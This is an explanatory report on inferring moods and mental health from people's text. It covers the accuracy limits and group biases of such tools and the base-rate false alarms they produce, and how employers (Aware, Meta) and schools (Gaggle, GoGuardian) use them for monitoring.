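# Reading people's moods and mental states from their text: surveillance, fraud and safeguards

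## How software infers feelings from text, and how often it is wrong

Sentiment analysis software scores text as positive, negative or neutral, or places it on a scale from negative to positive. Companies use it to sort product reviews and track public opinion of a brand, where it hardly matters who wrote any one message. The same methods can also be run on one person's emails, school essays or chat history. Employers, schools, chatbot companies, immigration agencies and scammers have all used them to work out whether someone is angry, lonely, suicidal, disloyal or lying.

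Emotion recognition and mental-state inference go beyond the words to different degrees. Emotion recognition assigns a named emotion, such as anger or fear, to a person or to what they have written. (It can also use a face or voice, which European law treats as biometric data, unlike written words.) Mental-state inference draws conclusions about someone's mood, distress, intentions or mental health from data they did not give for that purpose. A "negative" score for a kettle review describes the review, while "angry" seems to describe the reviewer. "Depressed" describes the reviewer's health, which a doctor would not diagnose from the review alone.

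### One message, three methods

Suppose an employee writes to a colleague: "Great, they moved the deadline again. This job is killing me."

The simplest method uses a list that gives each word a number, and the program adds up the numbers for the words it finds. If a message's only listed words are "great" (+3) and "killing" (−3), it scores zero and the program reports it as neutral. But if "great" is sarcastic and "killing" is a figure of speech, both scores are misleading, and the two errors happen to cancel. Dialect causes similar trouble. In Boston, "wicked tired" means "very tired", but a list may subtract points for "wicked". *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021), which lists fifty considerations for people who build or buy such systems, points out that words change meaning from one domain to another, and that the associations in a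 list reflect how particular people saw those words at a particular time. An advantage of word lists is that anyone can check the sums.

To train a classifier, people label a set of texts by hand, and a program adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. The program must first convert the text to numbers. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 publications and found methods ranging from plain word counts to embeddings (strings of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another) and transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For the work message, a classifier returns a probability for each label, such as 55% anger, 30% joy and 15% sadness. If it was trained on product reviews, where "great" is mostly praise, the probability of joy will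 be too high. Mohammad warns that an off-the-shelf system will probably do badly on texts from a different domain or period. Some systems are also less accurate on text by African Americans, and some have rated sentences as angrier merely because they mention African Americans.

A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, can infer feelings without any labelled examples. A user can ask how the writer feels and whether anyone should worry, and the model might reply that the writer is frustrated and sarcastic, is possibly in early burnout, and warrants moderate concern. This method is the most likely of the three to catch the sarcasm, but it will also answer questions that the message cannot settle, such as whether the writer is burned out. The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) compared having a language model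 assess social media users through standard depression questionnaires with simply telling GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether the user was depressed. The simple instruction, which is what a busy manager would type, gave some of the worst results.

None of the three has the colleague's background knowledge. The colleague may have heard the second sentence every Friday for six years. If the client has pushed the deadline back by a month, "great" may be sincere. Mohammad grants that more context would help, but collecting more information about a person to improve a system's guess also intrudes further on that person's privacy.

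### What the text expresses, what the writer feels, what the writer will do

Most readers would agree that the message expresses irritation. Their agreement doesn't show whether the writer feels irritated, is exhausted, or is cheerfully playing the weary professional. Predicting whether the writer will resign or fall ill is a third, separate task.

Mohammad's case for keeping these apart starts from how developers build and test their systems. Typically, people who did not write a text label the emotion they perceive in it, and developers take the majority view where the labels differ. The system learns to reproduce those labels, and developers then test it against other labels of the same kind. A high score therefore shows that the system agrees with most readers. Nobody has checked how the writer felt, so the score is not evidence of that, and still less of what the writer will do later.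 Mohammad concludes that such systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional state", and adds that they are often inaccurate even as a measure of what people are trying to convey. Buyers make the problem worse when they assume that a product measures whatever they want to know.

Mohammad accepts that people routinely read each other's feelings from text without certainty, and get by. On Mohammad's reading of the research, language is better evidence of a person's inner state than a facial expression is. A system that detects a small part of what people feel may be useful, as an imperfect translation is. Such systems are least reliable for individuals. A trend across tens of thousands of messages can be meaningful even if many single scores are wrong, but a system often has little information about any one person and relies instead on how other people write.

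In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues had 123 American social media users upload a total of 729 of their own posts and tick which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed. Six other people and five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled each post. The researchers scored these labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of labels given that matched the writer's) with recall (the share of the writer's labels that were found) and runs from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.40. People who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of those scored 0.28.

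The models beat the human readers, but both did badly. Part of the reason is that the test had 28 options and gave no credit to a reader who picked "joy" where the author picked "excitement". The models also dated from 2023 and 2024, and a current one might well do better. But some of the error is unavoidable because the posts don't contain enough information. One author introduced a pet dove in two short, factual sentences and a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others marked emotional-sounding posts as neutral. As Li and colleagues observe, "I love morning classes" can express delight or annoyance, and a reader can't tell which from those four words alone. The researchers asked authors what their posts expressed, which is the easiest of the three questions. Agreement might have been lower still if they had asked what the authors felt while typing.

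### Depression and suicide risk: the evidence

Researchers have tried to detect depression from social media posts for more than a decade. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* (2017) describes the early attempts. De Choudhury and colleagues found that Twitter users became less socially active and more negative in tone before the onset of depression. Schwartz and colleagues used status updates and answers to a personality survey to estimate how depressed 28,749 Facebook users were. Coppersmith and colleagues found an easy way to label users. They searched for tweets such as "I was diagnosed with depression today" and compared the people who posted them with everyone else.

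That shortcut spread, but the label shows only that somebody posted a sentence. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews that such a post is not a verified diagnosis. It also cites a test in which models trained on common social media stand-ins for a diagnosis did poorly on patients who had a clinical one. Fisher and colleagues left studies based only on social media out of their review, partly because many are circular. In those studies, annotators read the posts to decide who is depressed, and the model then predicts their decision from the same posts.

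Studies that check predictions against an independent measure report much weaker results. They usually use the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about recent symptoms, on which a score of 10 or more commonly counts as probable depression (the PHQ-8 drops the item on suicidal thoughts). According to *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), predictions from people's Facebook posts and text messages correlate with their PHQ scores at 0.29 to 0.39. A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores. For predictions from Instagram posts, the AUC is 0.63, which means a 63% chance of ranking a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

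Text from interviews and questionnaires seems to give better results. Fisher and colleagues pooled 43 studies and found an accuracy of 0.80. Pooled balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed people correctly identified and the share of others correctly cleared, was 0.71, but only 16 studies contributed to it. Structured clinical interviews gave 0.84 and answers to open-ended questions 0.75. The interview figure may be too high. More than half the studies in the wider review used a single family of recordings, the best-known part of which is 189 interviews by a virtual interviewer under human control. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation* reports that many models built on those interviews owed their accuracy to the interviewer's scripted questions, not to what the participants said.

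Large language models have changed the scale of this work more clearly than its accuracy. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) scored 469,692 Reddit posts for depression risk using models that run without specialised hardware. Its best model reached an F1 of 0.75 on a benchmark of depression-related emotions, slightly below the 0.80 of a model trained for the purpose. The material has also become more intimate. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) uses chat histories donated by 766 people, about 240 conversations each, along with their PHQ-8 scores. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the conversations for features such as loneliness and help-seeking, and they treat the labels as exploratory and not clinically validated.

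*Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) found that language models did well at sorting posts in public datasets into depressed and not depressed, even without examples to learn from, but struggled to grade severity. The first result is only as reliable as the datasets' labels, because a model can score well by repeating labelling errors, and such errors can be common. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) labelled posts on the social network Bluesky automatically, with the help of a language model, and compared the labels with a reference set adjudicated by people. On mental health disclosure, the two agreed 55.6% of the time. The automatic labels caught nearly 98% of the posts that people had judged to be disclosures, but only about 28% of the posts they flagged were disclosures. Recurring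 causes of error included sarcasm, metaphor, advocacy, missing context and talk about other people's troubles.

The most informative recent test, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), gave five language models the transcripts of 555 interviews in which people talked about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms, so the transcripts are closer to ordinary talk than a clinical interview is. Every participant had also gone through a structured diagnostic interview with a trained clinician. Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86, depending on the model and the condition, with the highest figure for depression.

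Only 81 of the 555 people had depression, so a program that answered "no" every time would have been 85% accurate, almost matching the reported 86%. For anxiety disorders, the best model reached 72%, slightly below the 73% that always answering "no" would have scored. The study also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which does not reward giving the same answer every time. On this measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.38, which is only modestly better than chance.

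Zhu and colleagues also looked at the cases that one of the better models, GPT-4.1 Mini, had missed. Its written explanations for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder often mentioned symptoms, but they also often mentioned coping, supportive friends or continuing to get a job done. The model tended to answer "no" when its explanation contained more of these remarks. The researchers stress that the explanations are only more output and may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. If the pattern holds up, tools of this kind will tend to overlook people who are ill but managing.

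Models have done better in narrower settings. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, cites a study of personal diaries in which a language model reached 90% accuracy after further training on the task. In another study, a model read short sentences completed by hospital patients and scored an AUC of 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk. Diaries and hospital tests are very different from office chat, though, where people may be joking with colleagues.

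### Differences between groups of writers

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same language signals depression in Black and White Americans. The study covered 868 Facebook users, with the two groups matched by age and gender, and each user had a score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Earlier research had found that depressed people say "I" and "me" more often. In this sample, that was true of White users but not of Black users. A model trained on White users' posts predicted depression in other White users with a correlation of 0.39, but in Black users with a correlation of only 0.13.

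A shortage of Black writers in the training data cannot fully explain the poorer results for Black users, because Rai and colleagues also trained a model on Black users' posts alone, with a similar amount of text. It did no better on Black users (0.13) and, oddly, somewhat better on White ones (0.20). They suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or may show in markers they had not examined, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objected that the setting could explain the result. Facebook posts are public and carry little context, and people who face prejudice have good reason to share their distress only in private conversations. That explanation seems at least as plausible. It also means that nobody can use the Facebook figures to judge whether such models would do better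 or worse on private messages.

Results for language models are more mixed. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested GPT-4o-mini on the virtual-interviewer recordings and found a balanced accuracy of 0.79 for women and 0.69 for men. It outperformed an older trained classifier overall and had a smaller gender gap in the share of depressed people it identified. Instructing it to treat everyone fairly narrowed that gap further but did not reliably reduce racial gaps. The racial comparison included only nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression, too few to support firm conclusions.

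Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern by sex, with all five models more accurate on depression in men. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women. If fewer of the men were depressed, "no" was more often the right answer for them, which could explain some of the gap. On anxiety, four of the five models were less accurate for non-White participants, by 8 to 15 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 Mini was equally accurate for both groups. No single group fared consistently worse across all the conditions, so a buyer would have to test the model on the people it is meant for.

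### Why a good tool gives mostly false alarms

All these figures come from samples in which the condition is fairly common. Employers and schools screen populations in which it is rare, so a person they flag is less likely to have it.

In a group of 10,000 people where 1% are in crisis (the base rate), a tool might catch 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flag 10% of the others, which is better than most of the results above. It would flag 90 of the 100 people in crisis and miss 10. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 others, all of them false positives. Of the 1,080 people flagged, only 90, or one in twelve, would be in crisis, a precision of 8.3%.

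In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the tool catches (its sensitivity) and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The precision here is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. If the same tool were tested on a sample in which half the people are in crisis, its precision would be 90%, and a vendor could truthfully quote that figure.

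Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found the same problem in real data as in the invented example. They pooled 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records, insurance claims and registries. These studies predicted actions rather than feelings, and they used medical histories, whereas an employer or a school has only messages. The tools identified between 45% and 82% of cases, and their estimated precision was between 6% and 17%. The 82% figure comes from studies that compared people already known to have harmed themselves with a selected group of others, often in equal numbers, which makes tools look more accurate than they are. In studies that followed a whole population, the tools rated more than half of the people who later harmed or killed themselves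 as low risk.

The ratio *s*/*f* measures how much a flag should raise suspicion. It is 9 in the worked example and between 6.5 and 9.9 in the pooled results. Spittal and colleagues calculate the following for a ratio of 9:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.3% |
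| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 12.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 15.5% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 38.5% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 63.2% |

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. In the pooled results for suicide, sensitivity was 45%, and 5% of other people were wrongly flagged. Applied to the same 10,000 people with 100 in crisis, those rates give 45 correct flags and 495 false ones. This halves the number of false alarms, but precision is still 8.3%, and the tool now misses 55 people in crisis instead of 10. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment.

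A language model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on how common high-risk cases are among the people it screens. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a model working on English translations of the calls found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in its test set and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42. Its Arabic counterpart found 12 and raised 3 false alarms. The English model's precision was therefore about 73% (16 of 22 flags), but the test calls came from a crisis line and nearly a third were high-risk. If only 1% had been high-risk, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 6%, though error rates based on 18 high-risk cases are very uncertain. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not report sensitivity and false-alarm rates at clinically meaningful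 thresholds, so buyers often cannot do this calculation themselves.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the person sees a helpline number on the screen, eleven needless messages for each useful one may be acceptable. The same ratio is much harder to defend if the flag sends police to the person's home or goes into a personnel file.

### Wrong inferences and right ones

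These tools do harm partly by flagging people wrongly and by missing people who need help. The software may record a joke about a deadline as a sign of instability, or a student in real trouble may get no call because it found nothing. Better models, more context and tests on the right population would all reduce this kind of harm.

They would do nothing about the other sort, in which someone uses a correct inference against the person. Mohammad's examples of misuse include an insurer that raises a customer's premium after an analysis of social media posts points to a mental health condition, "accurately or inaccurately". Other examples are advertising aimed at people when they are emotionally vulnerable, and the use of software to detect people's attitudes to the authorities and persecute dissidents. In each case, a more accurate tool does more damage. The insurer's customer may not have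 wanted anyone to draw the inference, and if it was correct, an appeal on the ground that the software made a mistake would fail.

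## Employers who analyse staff messages

Employers control their staff's accounts on Slack and Microsoft Teams, and can connect software that reads every message. One vendor of such software is Aware, which Jeff Schumann founded in Columbus, Ohio, in 2017. *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, Field's report for the broadcaster CNBC, names those four companies, T-Mobile, Nestlé and AstraZeneca as customers, based on a list from Aware.

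### What Aware collects and how it scores messages

Aware's software for Microsoft Teams covers public and private channels, one-to-one and group chats, files, and any text it can extract from images, according to the company's datasheet. It also records edits and deletions, so a remark can stay in the archive after an employee removes it. The software then labels each message by language, keywords and sentiment, and flags any toxic speech.

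Aware built its sentiment model from anonymised workplace messages that people had labelled according to a fixed scheme. It contrasts this with models from Google and Microsoft, which it describes as trained on tweets, Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. The contrast is a fair selling point, because classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Aware also claims that its model is three times as accurate as leading rivals and "matches the human benchmark", but the datasheet includes no test results. If the benchmark is agreement with human labellers, matching it means judging a message's sentiment about as well as someone who doesn't know the sender.

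The datasheet lists toxic speech as a separate classifier but does not describe its training data. Aware told CNBC more generally that it trains its models on clients' messages and holds about 6.5 billion of them, from more than 3 million employees. Messages from staff at one company therefore help train models that score staff at another. When a new client signs up for the analytics product, the models take about two weeks to learn from its messages what is normal there.

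According to its listing in Microsoft's app store, Aware's product shows managers changes in collective mood, trending topics and "behavior anomalies", drawn partly from direct messages and private groups. Clients can add each employee's age, location, division, tenure or job function. Schumann gives the example that a client might learn that workers over 40 in one part of the United States dislike a policy because of its cost, while everyone else likes it.

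### When a manager can see a name

According to Schumann, the analytics product cannot flag individual employees. Aware's other main product, an eDiscovery tool (software for searching electronic records in an investigation), can identify them. The client chooses the "extreme risk" categories, such as violent threats, harassment or, at a bank, insider trading, and can add rules for particular phrases. When the software finds a match, it can give the employee's name to someone the client has designated, often in human resources.

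CNBC asked the customers which Aware products they used, and two answered. AstraZeneca said that it used eDiscovery but did not use analytics to monitor sentiment or toxicity. Delta said that it used both eDiscovery and analytics, to follow trends and sentiment as feedback from employees and others, and to retain legal records from its social media platform. Nestlé did not respond, and neither did Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron or Starbucks. Aware said that those last four used its technology for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of its business. A company can therefore be an Aware customer without scoring its employees' mood.

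Mimecast, an email security company, bought Aware in August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024). Mimecast's chief executive, Marc van Zadelhoff, praised Aware's team for its work "from a sentiment and security compliance perspective", as quoted in BankInfoSecurity's *Mimecast Acquires Aware to Advance Collaboration Security*.

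The new owner presents employees mainly as a source of risk. Mimecast (2024) describes Aware Search & Discover as a tool for security, legal, compliance and HR investigations, and it was still on offer to British public bodies in January 2026. Investigators can filter messages by user and by whether they are positive, negative or neutral. If they can apply both filters at once, as the datasheet implies, they can find every negative message a named person has written. Clients can restrict who has access, but Schumann's assurance that sentiment scores come without names covered only the analytics product, not this one.

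### Early warning of bullying and low morale

Employers have a reasonable case for some analysis of staff messages, most clearly to detect bullying by managers. A bullied employee may be afraid to report the person who assigns their work and decides on their promotion. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, cites a Harris Poll of more than 1,300 US workers in which six in ten said they had a toxic boss.

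Vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay now sell tools that use large language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying. Unlike older filters, which searched for forbidden words, these models also analyse tone, context and patterns across thousands of conversations. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that such a tool can track a manager's conduct over years and across several subordinates, including in messages that no colleague sees. It misses whatever happens in person, and may misread a harsh message that sets a legitimate limit or a joke between people who trust each other. He would use the output to decide which cases a person should look at first.

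That person could have many flags to review. Aware's typical customer has about 30,000 employees. Suppose each sends 20 messages a day and one message in 1,000 is bullying. A tool that caught 90% of the bullying and wrongly flagged only 1% of everything else would raise 540 correct flags a day and 5,994 false ones. These rates are invented, and a tool that flagged only repeated patterns would raise fewer alarms. To advises buyers to ask vendors for their real error rates, preferably checked by an outsider, and to compare the tool's performance across protected groups.

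The other argument for these tools is speed. A company that surveys its staff once or twice a year may learn of a problem months late. Schumann says Aware could show a bank that its workforce's mood had changed in the last 20 minutes. Anna Tavis of New York University calls surveys a "one-time snapshot" and very inaccurate, and expects data from workplace chat to replace much of what surveys do (quoted in Green, 2026, *Employee listening*).

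Others whom Green interviewed were less convinced. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner pointed out that sentiment analysis can detect a drop in a team's tone but not whether the workload, the manager or a reorganisation caused it, so somebody still has to ask. The main problem with surveys may also be that employers don't act on the results, rather than that surveys are slow, and employers can ignore a dashboard too. Green cites research by Perceptyx, a survey company, in which 71% of employees said their organisation shared survey results, 59% said it made plans to act on them, and 51% said things improved.

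Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, says language models can detect more than mood. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), he says they can show how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and "What's their intention?" Identifying intention is mental-state inference, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for sorting messages into positive and negative. Granger also has a commercial interest, since CNBC names Qualtrics as one of Aware's main competitors.

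### Chilled speech, retaliation and union organising

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". She was speaking of such tools in general. If she is right, the harm does not depend on the software's accuracy, because people will hold back if they believe that someone may use a message against them. The chilling effect would also distort the data, because if staff complained in person instead of in messages, the software would show morale improving even if it had not.

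Correct inferences about employees' moods make retaliation easier. A manager whose team's score has fallen may want to know who is unhappy, and an average for a small team can expose one member. An employer trying to stop union organising has even less need for names. If a client saw more negative messages about pay at one warehouse, along with the word "union", it would know to send lawyers there. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who organise, but it is hard for them to prove that an employer acted on a chart. CNBC's report does not show any Aware client using the product this way, but the product can track topics and sentiment by location and division, which is why the risk is a concern.

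Employees flagged by the software may also struggle to defend themselves. Jutta Williams, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, asked how they can do so without seeing all the data. Schumann replied that Aware's models make no decisions or recommendations about discipline, and that each flag comes with full context for the investigators. But the investigators work for the employer, and Schumann did not say that employees can see the same material.

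### The suit by 26 Meta employees

A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how little workers may be able to find out. In July 2026, 26 employees sued over the company's decision to lay off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. They claim that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to dismiss, and that a disproportionate number of those chosen had taken medical, parental or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*).

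In *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, Finet lists the systems in the complaint, none of which rates anyone's mood. They include an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents that draw on an employee's communications and documents, dashboards of how much each person uses AI, and AI-assisted performance reviews. The closest to Aware's business is an alleged productivity score computed from keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email. The plaintiffs object that the score falls when someone is on maternity leave, because they type nothing and send no messages.

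Some of the data collection is not in dispute. In April, Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) described internal memos about new software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US staff's computers and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta said it wanted the data to train AI models and would not use it in performance reviews. The plaintiffs allege wider collection. Their complaint, as summarised in Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, also cites public reports that Meta paused the programme in June, after a security incident exposed employees' private conversations and performance data across the company.

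The two sides disagree about whether any of this influenced the layoffs. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (Wiessner) quotes the judge, William Orrick, on the plaintiffs' difficulty: "they were not in the rooms where it happened". The plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, so Orrick felt bound to accept it at that stage.

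In the latest reported ruling, on 17 July 2026, Orrick refused to issue an emergency order halting the dismissals (MLex, *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees*, 2026). According to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits but had not shown irreparable harm, since back pay or damages could make up for most of what they stood to lose. Four of them held Meta-sponsored visas and might have had to leave the country, and Orrick ordered the company to explain how it had selected those four.

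According to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, Orrick said at a hearing on 24 August that the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a longer-lasting injunction and that the record did not persuade him they would probably succeed on the merits. No court has decided whether Meta used the data as the plaintiffs allege.

The public may never learn the answer, because the plaintiffs, like most US workers, have agreed to settle disputes with their employer in private arbitration. They can ask the arbitrator for an independent audit, which would examine the inputs and weights of the selection process and recompute the scores without penalising leave. But arbitration is confidential, and Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner that an employee who proved there that a system discriminated could not share the proof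 with colleagues.

### "Listening" and "monitoring"

Granger considers it acceptable for employers to listen to staff but not to monitor them. An employer that listens, in Granger's sense, tells its staff what it collects, looks only at aggregate results and punishes nobody. An employer that monitors often does so in secret, and staff face consequences for bad behaviour. As an example of listening, Granger describes a company that holds a quarterly webinar and announces that it will extract common themes from the questions people type.

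The example is easy to accept because people who type questions at a company webinar are already addressing the company, unlike two colleagues exchanging direct messages. Aware's analytics product draws on direct messages, so an employer could announce its use, see only group trends and punish nobody, yet still be analysing conversations that the participants thought were private. Granger would presumably call that listening, but many employees would disagree.

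The properties on each side of the line do not always occur together. An employer can disclose its eDiscovery tool in the staff handbook and still dismiss people based on what it finds, or keep every name out of its mood data and still close the unhappiest office. Granger's own advice does not fit the distinction neatly either. Granger advises employers trying to predict who will perform well or leave to combine behavioural data, surveys and comments. A prediction about who will leave is about individuals, even if the company collected the comments to find common themes.

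Meta promised not to use its keystroke data in performance reviews. It may well have kept that promise, but employees who doubted it could not check, and a judge had little evidence either. A distinction based on how the employer later uses the data gives staff little protection unless someone outside the company can inspect that use. Granger advises employers to earn trust by acting on surveys before they begin passive collection, which is sensible, though many employers would not meet that condition.

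### How workers judge emotion inference

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, asked two samples of US adults what they thought of such uses. One sample of 300 people was nationally representative by sex, age and race. The other had 385 people from groups that may be more exposed to harm (people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness). Participants judged 56 short scenarios in which an employer or a healthcare provider used software to infer emotions. The scenarios covered 14 purposes and two types of data (images and video, or speech and text).

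People's judgments were generally unfavourable but varied significantly with the employer's purpose. They were more positive when an employer wanted to support group-level mental health, improve its mental health resources or make the workplace safer. They disliked the idea of an employer using the software for medical diagnosis. Participants in the second sample had stronger privacy concerns but were also more positive about purposes that might bring better support or care. Judgments also depended on people's trust in the institution and how sensitive they considered emotional information.

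The preference for group-level support gives Granger's distinction some backing. The findings give less support to the idea that disclosure reassures staff. Every scenario assumed confidentiality and consent, which is more than many employees get, and most judgments were still unfavourable, so an employer cannot expect staff to be comfortable with monitoring just because it has told them about it. Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told Dunham that people who already trust their employer may believe monitoring is for their benefit, while those in a low-trust company see it as Big Brother. If so, the tools will meet the most resistance in low-trust companies, which are also where employers have the most to learn.

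The study recorded reactions to imagined situations and did not observe anyone at work, so it cannot show whether people write less, or less honestly, once the software is running. In earlier work on the same survey, the researchers found that participants saw possible benefits but feared that the technology could worsen the problems it was meant to solve.

### US notice laws and bills

The main US safeguard aimed at this kind of monitoring is a requirement that employers tell staff about it. Since 7 May 2022, New York has required employers that monitor email or internet use to give employees prior written notice, and Green reports similar laws in Connecticut and Delaware. Whether these laws cover a Slack analytics tool depends on what the tool collects. A more recent Maine law, LD 61, requires employers to tell workers about surveillance tools.

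Telling employees that they are monitored has some value, because a cautious employee can then keep complaints about a manager off Slack. But employees who are told only that the company monitors email do not learn that software also rates their messages for toxicity, how often it is wrong, or who sees the result. They also cannot easily refuse without finding another job. The European Union goes further than notice and bans emotion recognition at work, but the ban covers only biometric data, not written text.

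California regulates the use of automated systems in making decisions. Its rules took effect on 1 October 2025, and the Meta plaintiffs cite them. According to Dunham, the state was considering another bill in July 2026. Illinois's biometric privacy law restricts the use of voiceprints and face geometry, so it is relevant to software that analyses a recorded call but of little use against software that analyses the transcript.

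Discrimination law may cover cases that notice laws do not. Workers disciplined on the basis of racially biased emotion scores might have a claim of disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group disproportionately and the job doesn't require it. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has dropped some cases as a result. Workers can still bring their own claims, as the Meta plaintiffs have done. A worker challenging an emotion score would first have to discover that it existed, and then obtain enough of the employer's data to show how the scoring affected everyone else.

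## Schools that scan pupils' writing for signs of suicide or violence

American schools control the email accounts that pupils use for classwork, and often own the laptops too. Many pay a company to scan what pupils write there for signs that they may harm themselves or someone else. Gaggle is one of the biggest. Its software monitors around 6 million pupils in about 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, cites an estimate that Gaggle and rivals such as GoGuardian and Lightspeed together cover nearly half of US pupils.

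### From the pupil's keyboard to the school, and sometimes the police

*Beyond the Classroom*, a paper in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, describes how Gaggle scans emails, documents and images in school Google and Microsoft accounts. The scanning runs around the clock, even when a pupil logs in from a personal computer. If the algorithm detects a possible sign of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and telephones if the danger looks imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

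The school then decides what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye about getting three or four alerts a month, and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases.

GoGuardian sells a similar product called Beacon. The company developed its monitoring after a pupil died by suicide at a school that was testing its software, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. The first version matched keywords and produced thousands of needless alerts, so GoGuardian added AI, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). Gaggle includes human review as standard, but a Beacon product sheet from GoGuardian (2021) lists it as an optional service for "active planning" alerts. Schools without that service would have had to deal with the software's mistakes themselves.

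*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online for schools. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, including outside school, ten said they used AI to flag activity, and four gave individual pupils "risk" or "wellness" scores. Only six mentioned human reviewers. The study counts Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, probably because it relied on what the websites disclosed.

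### How many alerts are right

The companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts. The Associated Press obtained data from Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request and found the Polk County figures in recorded school board meetings (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). The Vancouver and Owasso figures come from the investigation with the Seattle Times. All four districts used Gaggle.

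| District | Period | Flagged | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 incidents | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of enrolment | About 1 in 4 pupils at one arts school |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | School year 2023–24 | Close to 1,000 alerts | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
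| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations |

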